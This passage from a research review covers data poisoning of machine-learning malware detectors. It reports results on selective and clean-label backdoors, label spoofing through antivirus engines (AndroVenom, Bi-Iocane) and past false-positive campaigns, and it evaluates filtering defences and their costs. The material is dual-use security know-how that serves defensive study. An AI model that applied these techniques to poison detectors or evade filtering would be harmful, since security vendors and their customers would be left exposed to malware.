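To find such a trigger, the attacker trains a local copy of the detector and adjusts the trigger and the copy in turn. Yang and colleagues tested the method on a neural network trained on about 100,000 Android apps. The poisoning rate was only 0.1%, or about 100 harmless apps. They tried ten malware families, including these five:

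| Family to protect | Its apps that evaded detection | Other malware that evaded detection with the same trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Airpush | 74.2% | 12.3% |

Across all ten families, the averages were 89% for the protected family and 33% for other malware, so the backdoor was selective but far from exclusive. It was least selective for families such as Cussul, whose common features also appear in much other malware. The detector's F1 score on clean apps stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 without poisoning.

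The attack also worked with less information and with real apps. When the attacker had a fifth of the training data, it succeeded between 78% and 93% of the time for the three families that Yang and colleagues tested further. In another test, they included two thirds of the target family's apps in the detector's training data, without the trigger and correctly labelled as malicious, and the attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time. This test is useful because an antivirus company will often have seen earlier versions of a family.

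To build working apps, Yang and colleagues produced the required features with pieces of code from benign apps. They found suitable code for only 2,171 of the 10,000 features, and the inserted code often changed other features too. The attack still succeeded 92.5% of the time for Mobisec, 79.1% for Leadbolt and 92.0% for Tencentprotect. It lost much less effectiveness than Severi and colleagues' attack did on Windows files, perhaps because the attacker still had thousands of features to choose from.

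Yang and colleagues measured how noticeable the backdoor was using MNTD, a program that learns from thousands of clean and backdoored models to tell the two apart. Its AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.960 against a conventional backdoor in the Android detector, but only 0.518 to 0.545 against the selective backdoors.

Selectivity may not explain the whole difference. For the conventional backdoor, MNTD trained on triggers made from the same kind of features as the real one, whereas for the selective backdoors its training triggers came from all 10,000 features. MNTD also missed the Cussul backdoor, which was barely selective, since it let through two thirds of other triggered malware. But MNTD still did no better than chance on the working apps when the researchers gave it the list of 2,171 features the attacker could use, so the unusual choice of features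 can't be the only reason it failed.

### Rare values or ordinary ones

After choosing the features for a trigger, the attacker has to give each one a value. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of picking these values, including choosing rare values, values typical of benign files, and values that often occur together. They kept the features and the LightGBM model fixed and poisoned 1% of the training set.

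They also varied which benign files carried the trigger, using either a random selection or the files most similar to malware. To measure detectability, they ran Isolation Forest, a program that looks for unusual items, and recorded the share of poisoned files it caught. The results for three of the eight methods show the trade-off:

| Dataset and choice of values | Success, random files | Success, malware-like files | Poison caught, malware-like files |
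|---|---|---|---|
| **EMBER 2018** | | | |
| Rare values | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| Values that occur together in benign files | 47% | 87% | 0% |
| Values copied from a typical benign file | 6% | 43% | 0% |
| **EMBER2024, 64-bit Windows files** | | | |
| Rare values | 16% | 99% | 100% |
| Values that occur together in benign files | 7% | 72% | 3% |
| Values copied from a typical benign file | 3% | 67% | 0% |

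Rare values made the strongest backdoors but were also the easiest to spot. The success rates come from models trained on all the poisoned files, so they don't apply to a company that runs the filter first. If the filter removes every poisoned file, the model doesn't learn the backdoor. A weaker trigger that the filter misses may therefore be more useful to an attacker.

The trade-off was much less severe when the poisoned files resembled malware. On EMBER2024, one of the other methods then reached 99% success with only 10% of the poison caught, whereas none of the eight methods exceeded 18% success with randomly selected files. The choice of files therefore mattered more on that dataset than the choice of values. This is somewhat encouraging for defenders, because an attacker who puts a trigger into whatever harmless programs are at hand may achieve little.

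Utomo and colleagues changed only the numbers that represent each file and ran each test three times. Some averages are uncertain, such as the 72% in the table, which has a standard deviation of nearly 18 points. Still, much the same attack, using rare values and randomly selected files, succeeded 78% of the time on EMBER 2018 but only 16% on EMBER2024. Severi and colleagues reported 41% with rare values on an earlier edition of EMBER.

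Xin and colleagues found a similar effect with detectors that read a file's raw bytes. They altered ordinary benign files until the detector rated them as suspicious, then added the trigger, rather than searching for benign files that already resembled malware. At a 1% poisoning rate, a random trigger alone succeeded 5% of the time against one detector and 10% against another. Using the altered files raised success to between 65% and 73% against the first detector, but only to about 14% against the second.

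The second detector was less resistant than that result suggests. When Xin and colleagues replaced the random trigger with one designed for the attack, the new trigger succeeded 65% of the time by itself and over 99% with the altered files. Resistance to a simple trigger is therefore weak evidence that a detector would resist a better one.

Benign files that look malicious can weaken a detector even without a trigger. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes experiments that added altered files from several generators to a detector's training set. Altered benign files reduced malware detection more than altered malware did.

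### How realistic are the assumptions?

Severi and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker has to know which features the detector uses. EMBER's feature list is public, but a company need not publish its own. The attacker could guess part of it, because any detector that reads Windows programs will probably use some of the same file properties. The experiments with substitute models don't test such guesses, because the substitutes had the same features as the target.

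In Xin and colleagues' attack, the attacker doesn't need to know which features the detector uses but must be able to query it and see a numerical score for each file. Their search used about 1,000 queries per file, so preparing 320 files would take about 320,000 queries. A company could make this harder by returning only a verdict or limiting the number of queries.

Poisoning a given percentage of the training data is harder when the dataset is larger. In EMBER, 1% is 6,000 files. For a company that trains on 50 million files, it would be 500,000, which is a lot to prepare and submit without anyone noticing. Manoj and Blum's result suggests that the attacker might not need to maintain the same percentage as the dataset grows, but none of these studies tested a fixed number of correctly labelled files in increasingly large training sets.

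An attacker may need to poison only a small number of files. The selective backdoor needed 0.1% of the data, and a company that updates an existing model may train it only on recent files. Xin and colleagues studied this kind of update with 32,000 files, 1% of which is 320.

The submitted files also have to enter the training set with benign labels. Xin and colleagues checked this by uploading samples of their altered files to VirusTotal, with a note saying they were harmless research files. On average, about 0.5 antivirus engines flagged each file, and only 1% of the files had five or more flags. They conclude that the files would mostly keep their benign labels.

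That is true under a threshold of five, but some datasets, such as EMBER2024 and LAMDA, accept a file as benign only if no engine flags it. The altered files averaged half a flag each, so up to nearly half of them could have had at least one. A builder may also use only a small sample of the available benign files. If one in ten gets in, an attacker who needs 6,000 poisoned files in the training set has to submit 60,000.

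In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned files into the training sets themselves. They didn't test whether a file uploaded to a public platform would end up in a commercial detector's training data, so their success rates apply only once an attacker has completed that step, which is the hardest in practice. Evading one classifier may not be enough either, because security products often combine a classifier that analyzes files with other checks, including some that monitor a program's behavior as it runs.

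A backdoor may also become less effective as it is used. If another security product catches the triggered malware, those files can enter the next training set correctly labeled as malicious. In the three-feature example, 200 such files would make the trigger about twice as common in malware as in benign files. Retraining on that data would raise the trigger's weight from −4.4 to about +1, so the trigger would make a file more likely to be classified as malware. An attacker could delay this by using the trigger sparingly or by preparing a new one for each campaign.

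## Can an attacker make the labelling service give the wrong label?

Label spoofing makes the antivirus engines give an altered file the wrong label, unlike the backdoor attacks in the previous section, which leave every label correct. Unknown attackers used the technique before it had this name, against several antivirus companies between about 2009 and 2013. It worked partly because the companies relied on one another's verdicts.

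### How a false verdict spreads

In 2009, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the Russian security company Kaspersky to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's Securelist blog, describes this test and a larger one that Kaspersky ran itself and showed to journalists in January 2010. Kaspersky made 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over several days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged those ten files. The post gives no result for the other ten, which would show how many flags to expect when there is no false detection to copy.

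Kaspersky accepted that some flags probably came from heuristics, general rules for spotting suspicious files, rather than from copying. Its rival ESET, whose engine flagged none of the files, was more critical. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), several companies flagged only one or two of the files, and one company's scanner called them "suspicious" rather than malicious. The figure of 14 is therefore the most flags any one file received, and fewer than 14 companies may have copied systematically.

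Kaspersky's own engine made the same kind of mistake in March 2010, when it labelled a harmless test file from Panda, another antivirus company, as a backdoor from the Bredolab family. At first, only Panda's engine and a Symantec reputation check had flagged the file, according to Panda Security's *Automated false positives*. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, researchers from competing companies agreed that false positives can pass from one vendor to the next.

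A false verdict can also start without a company planting it. Boris Sharov, the head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had once sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified harmless files, with a note saying they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at once, and a week later half of the products did, although Dr.Web never had. Sharov described the test more than three years later and gave no data, so this is weaker evidence than Kaspersky's test, which journalists could repeat with the same files.

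### Attacks on antivirus companies

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malicious. Microsoft corrected the error within eight hours, but it had already affected hundreds of thousands of customers. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) gives Microsoft's explanation that, a day earlier, somebody had fed the company's automated systems hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other companies used to detect malware.

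Microsoft's system classified the planted files as malicious and automatically generated new signatures for them. At least one signature came from the harmless part of a planted file, so it also matched genuine software. This closely resembles data poisoning, because the system derived a wrong rule from examples an attacker had supplied, although the rule was a signature rather than a trained model.

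*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), the slides from the talk, reports about 300 altered harmless files between 6 March and 12 April. About 2,000 junk files, which also contained fragments of detection patterns, followed from the end of April. The attacker submitted both sets through VirusTotal, and many companies flagged the files and passed them on. Two of the files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. Its testers had received them through the industry's sharing network and trusted the companies that supplied them.

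Eugene Kaspersky (2015) describes a similar case at Kaspersky, the company he founded, in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*. In November 2012, its products wrongly flagged the Steam games client, Mail.ru's game centre and the QQ messaging program. Over the preceding months, the company had received several dozen copies of these programs with malicious code added, and had stored them as malware. When the real developers released updates, the company's system flagged the new versions because they were too similar to the stored copies. The cause would have been hard to trace because the false alarms began only when the developers changed their files.

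Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees made the main claim in iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, which carries a Reuters report from August 2015. They said the company had secretly tricked rivals into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, partly to punish those it believed were copying its work. In the same article, AVG's former technology chief described usually four waves of altered files a year for about four years, ending in early 2013, and Avast reported finding altered network drivers in many language versions.

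Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and described its 2010 test as a one-time experiment with harmless files that it had made public. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the attack on Microsoft. A second Reuters report, carried by techpartner.news as *Kaspersky allegedly threatened to 'rub out' rival, email claims* (2015), described 2009 emails in which Eugene Kaspersky allegedly called for an attack on AVG. In a further statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails "may not be legitimate". The attacks are well documented, since Microsoft, Kaspersky and AVG each described files sent to them, but the accusation against Kaspersky rests on anonymous sources and disputed emails.

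VirusTotal started a project called trusted source to address false alarms in general (VirusTotal, 2015). Large developers supply copies of their programs, and VirusTotal tags those files so that antivirus companies can ignore mistaken flags before others copy them. The tag protects the original files but presumably not altered copies, which are different files.

In a later case, McAfee researchers reported a large group of similar ransomware files on VirusTotal, which somebody had used a program to generate from one original (AVID, 2023). Some of these variants couldn't run but still received the same family label. AVID, a public database of AI failures, classes the case as data poisoning, although its account doesn't establish what the person intended or whether any detector became worse.

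### Why a small change can reverse a label

Many engines look for signatures, and a signature may match only a tiny part of a file. An attacker can therefore get a harmless program flagged by adding a known malicious fragment, even if the fragment never runs, and may get malware cleared by changing the fragment that the signature matches. Such a change may hardly affect a learned detector, which usually combines evidence from the whole file.

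For example, one of EMBER's features is the share of the file taken up by each possible byte value. Changing nine bytes in a million-byte file moves any share by at most 0.0009 percentage points. The change may reverse the engines' verdict, but the altered file's features stay almost the same as the original's. If the altered file enters the training set with the wrong label, the detector learns that label for the original too.

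An attacker should need far fewer files to get one chosen app flagged than to make the whole detector worse. Suppose a training set contains four genuine versions of a harmless app, all with similar features. If the attacker adds five spoofed copies labelled malicious, five of the nine similar apps (56%) carry the wrong label. With 100 copies, the share rises to 96%. But if the attacker spoofs one in a hundred harmless apps at random, correct labels remain a large majority in almost every group of similar apps.

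### AndroVenom

Lan and colleagues tested both goals on Android with AndroVenom, a method that hides a small, well-known malicious file inside a harmless app. To check that it deceives real engines, they first uploaded 160 spoofed apps to VirusTotal. Every one was flagged, by 13 of 62 engines on average. Adding the file required unpacking and rebuilding each app, so they also uploaded 20,284 apps that they had rebuilt without adding anything. No engine flagged any of those, which is strong evidence that the hidden file caused the flags.

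An average of 13 flags meets most threshold rules, including LAMDA's threshold of four, but not a threshold of 20. The family-naming program AVClass also gave the spoofed apps the hidden file's family, so an attacker can choose the family name as well as the label.

Lan and colleagues then simulated the poisoning, to avoid filling VirusTotal with mislabelled apps. They used about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, and trained on 80% of them. They tested three feature sets: Drebin, which records items such as permissions and function calls; MaMaDroid, which records how one function call follows another; and MalScan, which measures how central each function is in the app's network of calls. In the first experiment, they changed the labels of randomly chosen harmless apps to "malicious". The table gives the share of malware detected when each detector's cut-off allows a false-positive rate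 of 0.1%:

| Features and model | No poisoning | 1% poisoned (328 apps) | 20% poisoned (6,575 apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear classifier | 60.1% | 56.9% | 23.4% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 71.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 7.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 40.8% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 56.2% |

The paper's introduction gives the damage from 1% poisoning as 15%, but the detectors in this experiment lost between 1.3 and 11.6 percentage points. The neural network lost the most, but even without poisoning its results had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across ten random splits of the data. When the cut-off allowed a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector lost more than two points.

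The damage also looks modest when measured in false alarms. If the three Drebin detectors had to keep catching 95% of malware, 1% poisoning would add between 10 and 70 false alarms per 10,000 harmless apps. The severe damage in the last column of the table comes from an extreme attack. The poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set, and only harmless apps were mislabelled, so at 20% about two fifths of the harmless apps carried the wrong label.

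The second experiment tried to get one harmless app, TikTok, flagged as malware. Lan and colleagues added slightly different copies of it to the training set, all labelled malicious, and repeated the test on ten random splits. Five copies make up 0.015% of the training set. The table shows how often the detector then flagged the real TikTok app:

| Features and model | 5 copies, 1% false positives | 5 copies, 0.1% false positives | 100 copies, 0.1% false positives |
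|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear classifier | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Five files were usually enough when the detector was set to a 1% false-positive rate. At 0.1%, a detector flags only the apps with the highest scores, so the copies have to push TikTok's score further. Against the linear classifier, even 1,000 copies failed. A company that keeps false alarms very low therefore gains some protection from this attack, but it misses more malware.

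None of these attacks noticeably changed the detection of other malware at a 1% false-positive rate, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal them. However, TikTok was the only target, and an app that closely resembles many correctly labelled training examples might need more copies. The copies were also just altered versions of the numbers that represent the app, not real files.

### Bi-Iocane

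Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, object that AndroVenom depends on hiding the malicious file in a part of the app that Drebin, MaMaDroid and similar programs don't read. A detector that did read this part could learn to associate the hidden file with malware, and might then still classify the original app as harmless. The objection is correct, but it may matter less in practice because some of the hidden files are under 100 bytes, and a detector that considers the whole app might give them almost no weight. Yang and colleagues rely on much the same argument for their own attack.

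The Bi-Iocane method works on Windows programs and makes no assumption about which parts of a file the detector reads. It can also get malware labelled benign. Against single engines, it succeeded on 91% of malware on average, ranging from 83% for Microsoft Defender to 99% for Vba32, after changing about nine bytes per million. It was less reliable at getting harmless programs flagged, which worked to some extent on ten of the 13 engines. The average success rate was 86% on those ten and 66% across all 13.

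To test the effect on detectors, Yang and colleagues chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets. For each target, they made an altered file with the wrong label, produced slightly different copies of it, and added them to a training set of roughly 170,000 files. They then retrained eight detectors, which ranged from an EMBER-style model to neural networks that read a program as an image, and tested them on the original, unaltered targets. The labels came either from Microsoft Defender alone or from 13 engines together:

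| Planted files per target | Share of the training set | Success with Defender's labels | Success with 13 engines' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 65% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.03% | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 98% | 92% |

The last row is the paper's main result, an attack success rate of 92.08% at a poisoning rate of 0.06% per target. But the researchers poisoned all 60 targets at once, which took about 6,000 files (about 100 for each target), or 3.7% of the training set by the paper's count. Separate tests with a single target suggest that 100 files would be enough on their own. With 100 planted files, all eight detectors misclassified the WannaCry ransomware as harmless. In another test, all eight classified a genuine component of Kaspersky's antivirus software as malware.

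The detectors' average F1 score on clean files never fell by more than 0.15 percentage points. Some detectors were much easier to mislead with a few files than others. With five files per target and 13 engines' labels, the attack succeeded 85% of the time against one image-based detector and 23% against another.

Yang and colleagues labelled a file benign only if all 13 engines cleared it. Malware therefore had to evade every engine to be labelled benign, but a single flag was enough for a harmless program to be labelled malicious. Of the possible thresholds, one flag is the easiest for an attacker who wants a harmless program labelled malicious.

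The researchers also uploaded the 30 altered programs of each kind to VirusTotal, which gives a better idea of what would happen to a real dataset:

| | Average flags before | Average flags after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless programs | 0 | 25.9 |
| Malware | 52.4 | 29.4 |

An average of 26 flags would get a harmless program labelled malicious under any usual threshold. Malware with 29 flags would still be labelled malicious, so the attack reduced detections without changing the label. Yang and colleagues estimate that adapting the changes to all 70 or so engines would still alter only 0.063% of a file. This estimate covers only the size of the changes and doesn't show that one file could evade every engine and be labelled benign.

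Yang and colleagues designed their changes around 13 engines, yet on average the harmless programs gained 26 flags and the malware lost 23. Many engines they hadn't studied must have reacted to the same changes. This fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that groups of engines give almost identical verdicts. An attacker who deceives a few engines can therefore change the verdicts of many others, so a high threshold gives less protection than it would if the engines reached their verdicts independently.

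Yang and colleagues didn't require the planted files to run properly, because the detector trains only on their features. If a change breaks a piece of malware, "benign" may be the correct label for the altered file, but the detector would still learn to classify the working original as benign.

As in the backdoor experiments, the researchers themselves added the planted files to the training sets. They acknowledge that a real dataset builder might remove near-duplicates, scan files again later or check where they came from. It's also unclear, as with backdoors, whether a larger training set would require more planted files. At a rate of 0.06%, a set of 50 million files would need 30,000 planted files. But if the number needed depends on how many similar files have correct labels, as in the example of the four app versions, 100 might still be enough.

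### Altered malware with the wrong label

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) measured what happens if altered malware enters a training set labelled as benign. They produced two collections of altered files using five existing programs that modify malware until a detector misses it. They added some of these files to the training data of a LightGBM detector, then measured the evasion rate, the share of other altered malware that the detector classified as benign.

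On the first collection, the evasion rate was 26.1% before poisoning. It rose to 92.8% when the researchers added altered malware, all labelled benign, amounting to 0.5% of the training data. The detector's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996. The result resembles a backdoor triggered by the traces the modifying programs leave.

Adding the same files with correct labels made the detector stronger. Evasion generally fell below 26.1%, even when a tenth of the added files were mislabelled. When a fifth or more were mislabelled, evasion rose well above the original rate. On the second collection, where 72.9% of altered malware originally evaded the detector, adding the files still helped when a fifth were mislabelled.

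Košťál and Jureček warn that the first collection has little variety. A detector trained on it detected only 28% of the malware in the second collection, while one trained on the second detected 88% of the malware in the first. A small amount of poison affects similar files more easily, so the jump from 26.1% to 92.8% may be unusually large.

The researchers also assigned the wrong labels themselves, to simulate a company that labels new files with another detector that the altered malware also fools. Labels from VirusTotal would probably be wrong much less often, because most of the leading antivirus products resisted the altered files. In an earlier test that Košťál and Jureček cite, one of the modifying programs reduced the average number of flags from about 47 to 35, still far above any usual threshold. A company that relies on a single engine is more vulnerable, since Bi-Iocane got at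 least 83% of malware past each of the 13 engines when it targeted them one at a time.

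## Which defences catch poisoned samples, and at what cost?

Before training a detector, a company can search its dataset for planted files and remove them. Tools for finding accidental label errors can miss these files because they look for labels that don't fit the surrounding data, and an attacker can make the labels fit. A clean-label backdoor uses files whose labels are correct. Label spoofing produces wrong labels, but they can still look consistent if the planted files resemble one another and share the same label.

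Suppose a filter deletes any file whose label differs from the labels of most of its 11 nearest neighbours. The harmless app in the earlier example has four genuine versions in the dataset. If an attacker adds five spoofed copies labelled malicious, each copy's neighbours are the other four copies, the four genuine versions and three other harmless apps. Seven of the 11 are labelled benign, so the filter deletes the copy. If the attacker adds 100 copies, most of each copy's neighbours are other copies, so the filter keeps them all. It deletes the four genuine versions, because each has only three neighbours labelled benign.

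Lan and colleagues tested one such filter, Deep k-NN, against their AndroVenom attack, with 100 altered copies of TikTok in the training set. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack succeeded in 70% to 100% of trials without the filter, depending on the detector, and in 90% to 100% with it. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the filter stopped the attack completely on the MalScan detector, but the share of malware MalScan detected fell from 63% to 15% or less. MalScan may have stopped flagging TikTok only because it was flagging so few apps. The filter reduced detection almost as much when the training set contained no poison.

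Noise filters can also fail when the attacker only changes labels, which should be the easiest case for them. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack on image classifiers that plants a backdoor by changing 3% of the training labels. In a test where the backdoor made the classifier label dogs as cats, confident learning removed 2,728 images, and the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time. Another filter, which compares each image with the average of each class, removed the same number of images, and the attack succeeded 25.7% of the time.

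Confident learning had the slightly higher AUC (0.959 compared with 0.951). AUC measures the whole ranking from most to least suspicious, but a filter deletes only the top of the list, where confident learning found about half as many of the changed labels. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that a filter will protect the retrained model.

### What the filters look for

One filter used against poisoning is Isolation Forest, an outlier detector that repeatedly splits the files at random feature values. It flags unusual files because they end up alone after only a few splits. This works well if the trigger uses rare values, and poorly if it uses values that many benign files share.

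Files with the same trigger share several feature values, so they should form a tight group that a clustering filter can detect. Ordinary benign files, such as successive versions of one program, also form tight groups, so the filter needs a rule for which groups to treat as suspect.

A third family of defences examines a neural network's internal representation, the list of numbers into which the network converts each file before classifying it. Spectral signatures, for example, finds the direction in which these numbers vary most and removes the files farthest along it. But a network trained on poisoned data has already learned to treat the poison as normal. Dey and Islam ran the same neighbour check on two representations of their dog and cat images. The check had an AUC of 0.546, barely better than guessing, on the poisoned network's representation, and 0.967 on one from a public image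 model that was not trained on the images' labels.

Some filters use the model's loss on each file. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates files whose loss is suspiciously low, on the assumption that a network learns a trigger unusually fast. Xin and colleagues tested it on their backdoor, in which the planted files look like malware and are therefore hard to learn. The method isolated none of the 320 planted files for one detector and eight for the other. On the first detector, the repair step that followed cut accuracy on clean files from 98.9% to 56.0%, and the attack still succeeded 99.85% of the time.

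A defender can also train the detector with and without a batch of new files, and reject the batch if including it lowers accuracy on trusted files. This check is suited to detecting attacks that aim to reduce overall accuracy. It should do little against backdoors or targeted attacks, which hardly change overall accuracy.

DPA, an ensemble defence, splits the training set into parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote, so a planted file can influence only one vote. Its mathematical guarantee is weak. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, cite a result on a standard image dataset where using 250 parts guaranteed that half of the verdicts would stay the same if up to nine training images were added or removed. They consider such methods unsuitable for security products because they make the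 detector much less accurate.

### Results against malware attacks

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training are largely ineffective against clean-label attacks. The results for malware are more mixed. In the table, "feature-importance backdoor" refers to the attack in which SHAP is used to choose the trigger, and "selective backdoor" refers to the one that protects a single malware family.

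| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-importance backdoor, rare trigger values | Isolation Forest | Attack success fell from 41% to 1% |
| The same | Clustering | 41% to 26% |
| The same | Spectral signatures | 41% to 29% |
| Feature-importance backdoor, trigger that blends in | Isolation Forest | 17% to 16% |
| Feature-importance backdoor, 4% of the training set | Clustering combined with loss, by Severi and colleagues | 99% to 7% |
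| Selective backdoor | Four defences, including STRIP and MNTD | None was effective |
| Rare trigger values, tested by Utomo and colleagues | Isolation Forest | Caught all or nearly all planted files |
| Uninfluential values that often occur together, same study | Isolation Forest | Caught 1% to 10% of planted files; unfiltered, the attack succeeded 79% to 99% of the time |
| AndroVenom, aimed at TikTok | Deep k-NN | 70–100% before, 90–100% after |
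| Bi-Iocane | Loss-based filtering, the strongest of six defences | 92.08% to 82.14% |

In the first row, Isolation Forest removed all 6,000 planted files, along with 11,184 of the roughly 300,000 benign ones, or about 4%. Clustering removed more than 100,000 benign files and still missed over a third of the planted files. Isolation Forest did well only when the researchers restricted it to the 32 most important features, and on the full set it found about 1% of the planted files. The defender therefore has to guess roughly which features the attacker used.

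Other filters also miss many files with blended triggers. Utomo and colleagues repeated their test with clustering, which caught 64% to 77% of the files with two conspicuous kinds of trigger but 27% to 44% of those with two subtler kinds. Spectral signatures caught 59% to 98% of the first group and 1% to 10% of the second.

STRIP, one of the four defences tried on the selective backdoor, examines files when the detector is in use. It mixes a file's features with those of many other files and checks whether the verdict stays the same, as it should if a strong trigger is present. Its AUC was 0.80 against an ordinary backdoor but below 0.5 against the selective one. The selective trigger works only together with one family's features, so it probably loses its effect when STRIP mixes in other files.

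The best result against a strong backdoor comes from the 2024 defence by Severi and colleagues. It keeps the 16 most important features, groups the files labelled benign, and assumes the largest group is clean. It trains a model on that group and all the malware, then adds the groups the model classifies best, retraining after each addition. Poisoned files tend to be left until last because a model that hasn't learned the trigger classifies them badly. The defence then discards groups whose loss changes abnormally when the model trains on them.

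This procedure needs no trusted files, and it kept attack success between 1% and 7% at every poisoning rate from 0.5% to 4%, even for triggers that blend in. The retrained detector wrongly flagged 2.0% to 2.4% of clean files. When the researchers instead kept the suspicious files and overwrote only their important features, the false-positive rate was lower, at about 1.7%, but the attack still succeeded 19% to 47% of the time.

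The experiment used 60,000 files and two runs per setting, and the attacks were not designed to evade this defence. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mix important and unimportant features so that the planted files no longer group together. This would probably weaken the attack as well. Dey and Islam found that adapting an attack to the defence can make a large difference, at least for images. When the attacker knew how the best filter scored images and chose which labels to change accordingly, that filter caught only 1.4% of the changed labels, while a cruder neighbour check caught 58.5% of them.

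For Bi-Iocane, Yang and colleagues set five of the six defences to remove the most suspicious 5% of each class, about 8,500 files in all. Roughly 6,000 files were planted, so the filters could have removed the poison, but they removed the wrong files. The average attack success of 82.14% for loss-based filtering also looks slightly too low, because the paper's figures for the eight detectors average 82.9%. Much of the improvement came from one image-based detector, on which attack success fell from 100% to 55%. On the other seven, it fell by only about four points on average.

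Bi-Iocane still had an 86% success rate against DPA, the sixth defence. Yang and colleagues split the data into five parts, so each part would still contain about 20 of the 100 copies for each target if the copies were spread evenly. In their earlier tests, 10 to 25 copies in the whole training set were usually enough for the attack to succeed.

### A detector that retrains on new files

Many companies regularly retrain their detectors on newly collected files, which gives attackers repeated opportunities to insert poisoned samples. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) simulates one round of this process with 12,500 Windows files. In the simulation, a company adds files from an outside feed to its private training set. The attack is called "gray-box" because the attacker can't see the company's model or private data but has public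 data and knows roughly which features the model uses.

The attacker trains a stand-in detector on the public data, alters working malware to get it past the stand-in, and puts the results into the feed. The alterations add material from benign programs, either extra sections or entries in the import table, which lists the outside functions a program uses. To measure the damage, the researchers labelled the altered malware benign and retrained the company's LightGBM detector:

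| | Poisoning rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Detector's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.60 |
| Lightest alteration | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.79 |
| Heaviest alteration | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.70 |

The lightest alteration did the most harm with the fewest files. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that slightly altered malware lies closer to the detector's decision boundary. The alteration itself seems to have mattered little. Their figures imply that about 31% of the malware passed the stand-in unaltered, and the lightest alteration raised this only to 32.6%. When they added the altered files with correct labels, the detector's performance stayed stable, so the wrong labels caused the damage.

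The loss of recall may also be less serious than it looks. The false-positive rate also fell, and the AUC fell only from 0.9922 to 0.9918, so the detector still ranked malware above harmless files almost as well as before. Most of the change may therefore come from the higher cut-off. The company sets its cut-off to keep false alarms rare, and malware labelled benign counts as a false alarm when it scores high, which pushes the cut-off up. If that is what happened, setting the cut-off on a few thousand trusted files could recover much of the lost recall.

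Dolejš and colleagues then tested a filter that checks files before they enter the training set. It consists of three LightGBM models trained on separate data, each of which sees a different aspect of a file. A file gets in only if all three models agree on it, and the company can send the rest to an analyst. Against the most heavily altered malware, the results were:

| Model | Share of poisoned files stopped |
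|---|---|
| Distribution of byte values | 25.0% |
| Text strings and libraries | 18.4% |
| File structure | 94.2% |
| All three combined | 95.6% |

The structural model accounted for nearly all of the detections, and the other two added 1.4 points. This is unsurprising, since the attacker had changed the files' structure. An attack that left the structure alone might get past the filter much more often. The 95.6% rate is also for the heaviest alteration, which barely reduced recall. Dolejš and colleagues describe import-table changes as highly detectable too, but they conclude that heavier changes are easier to catch, so the rate could be lower for the lighter alteration that did the most harm.

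The filter kept 84.5% of clean files, so 155 of every 1,000 clean files would need an analyst's attention or be lost. The models disagree on these files, which probably include many new and unusual programs. In a real company, this loss would recur with every batch, and the attack might too, but the experiment covered only one round.

### What a filter throws away

Planted files are usually rare, so even an accurate filter discards mostly clean ones. Suppose a training set has 1,000,000 files, 600 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of the poison but also discards 3% of the clean files. It removes 0.95 × 600 = 570 poisoned files and 0.03 × 999,400 = 29,982 clean ones. Under 2% of what it discards is poison. The same calculation for other cases gives:

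| Case | Poisoned files removed | Clean files removed | Poison among removed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 poisoned files | 570 | 29,982 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 poisoned files | 9,500 | 29,700 | 24% |
| No poisoned files | 0 | 30,000 | 0% |
| 600 poisoned files, filter with the rates of Dolejš and colleagues | 574 | 154,907 | 0.4% |

A company doesn't know in advance which row applies, though on most days it is presumably the third. An analyst could recover the clean files by checking everything the filter removes. At five minutes a file, this would take about 2,500 hours in the first row, more than a year's work for one person.

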